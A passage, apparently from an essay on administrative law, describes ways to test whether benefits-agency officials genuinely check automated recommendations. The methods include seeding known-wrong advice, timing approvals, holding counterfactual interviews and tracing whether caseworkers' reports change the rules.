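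Frequent overruling can be misleading too. Testers could mix 200 recommendations they know are wrong with 200 correct ones, and make sure none of the resulting decisions reaches a claimant. If officials overrule 160 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones, they are using their judgement fairly well. Officials who overrule 40 of each may look independent but cannot tell good advice from bad.

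Approving recommendations faster than anyone could check them is another clue that an official isn't reviewing them properly. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes random audits to catch people who do this. An official who approves 200 claims in a six-hour day spends less than two minutes on each, while a full check at the benefits agency takes 45 minutes.

The agency should also ask officials to explain some of their decisions using only the documents. A fluent explanation is weak evidence of understanding by itself, since people can invent reasons for a decision they merely approved. The interviewer should change a fact, such as a child's age or the date someone lost a job, and ask what the decision would be now. Someone who understands the rules can usually answer, or at least knows what to look up.

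Finally, auditors can check whether officials have any influence over the rules. They could trace the last 20 problems that caseworkers reported and count how many led to a change in the guidance, the software or the law. They should also ask who made each change. If the supplier still decides how to interpret the benefit rules, the handover has been mostly nominal.
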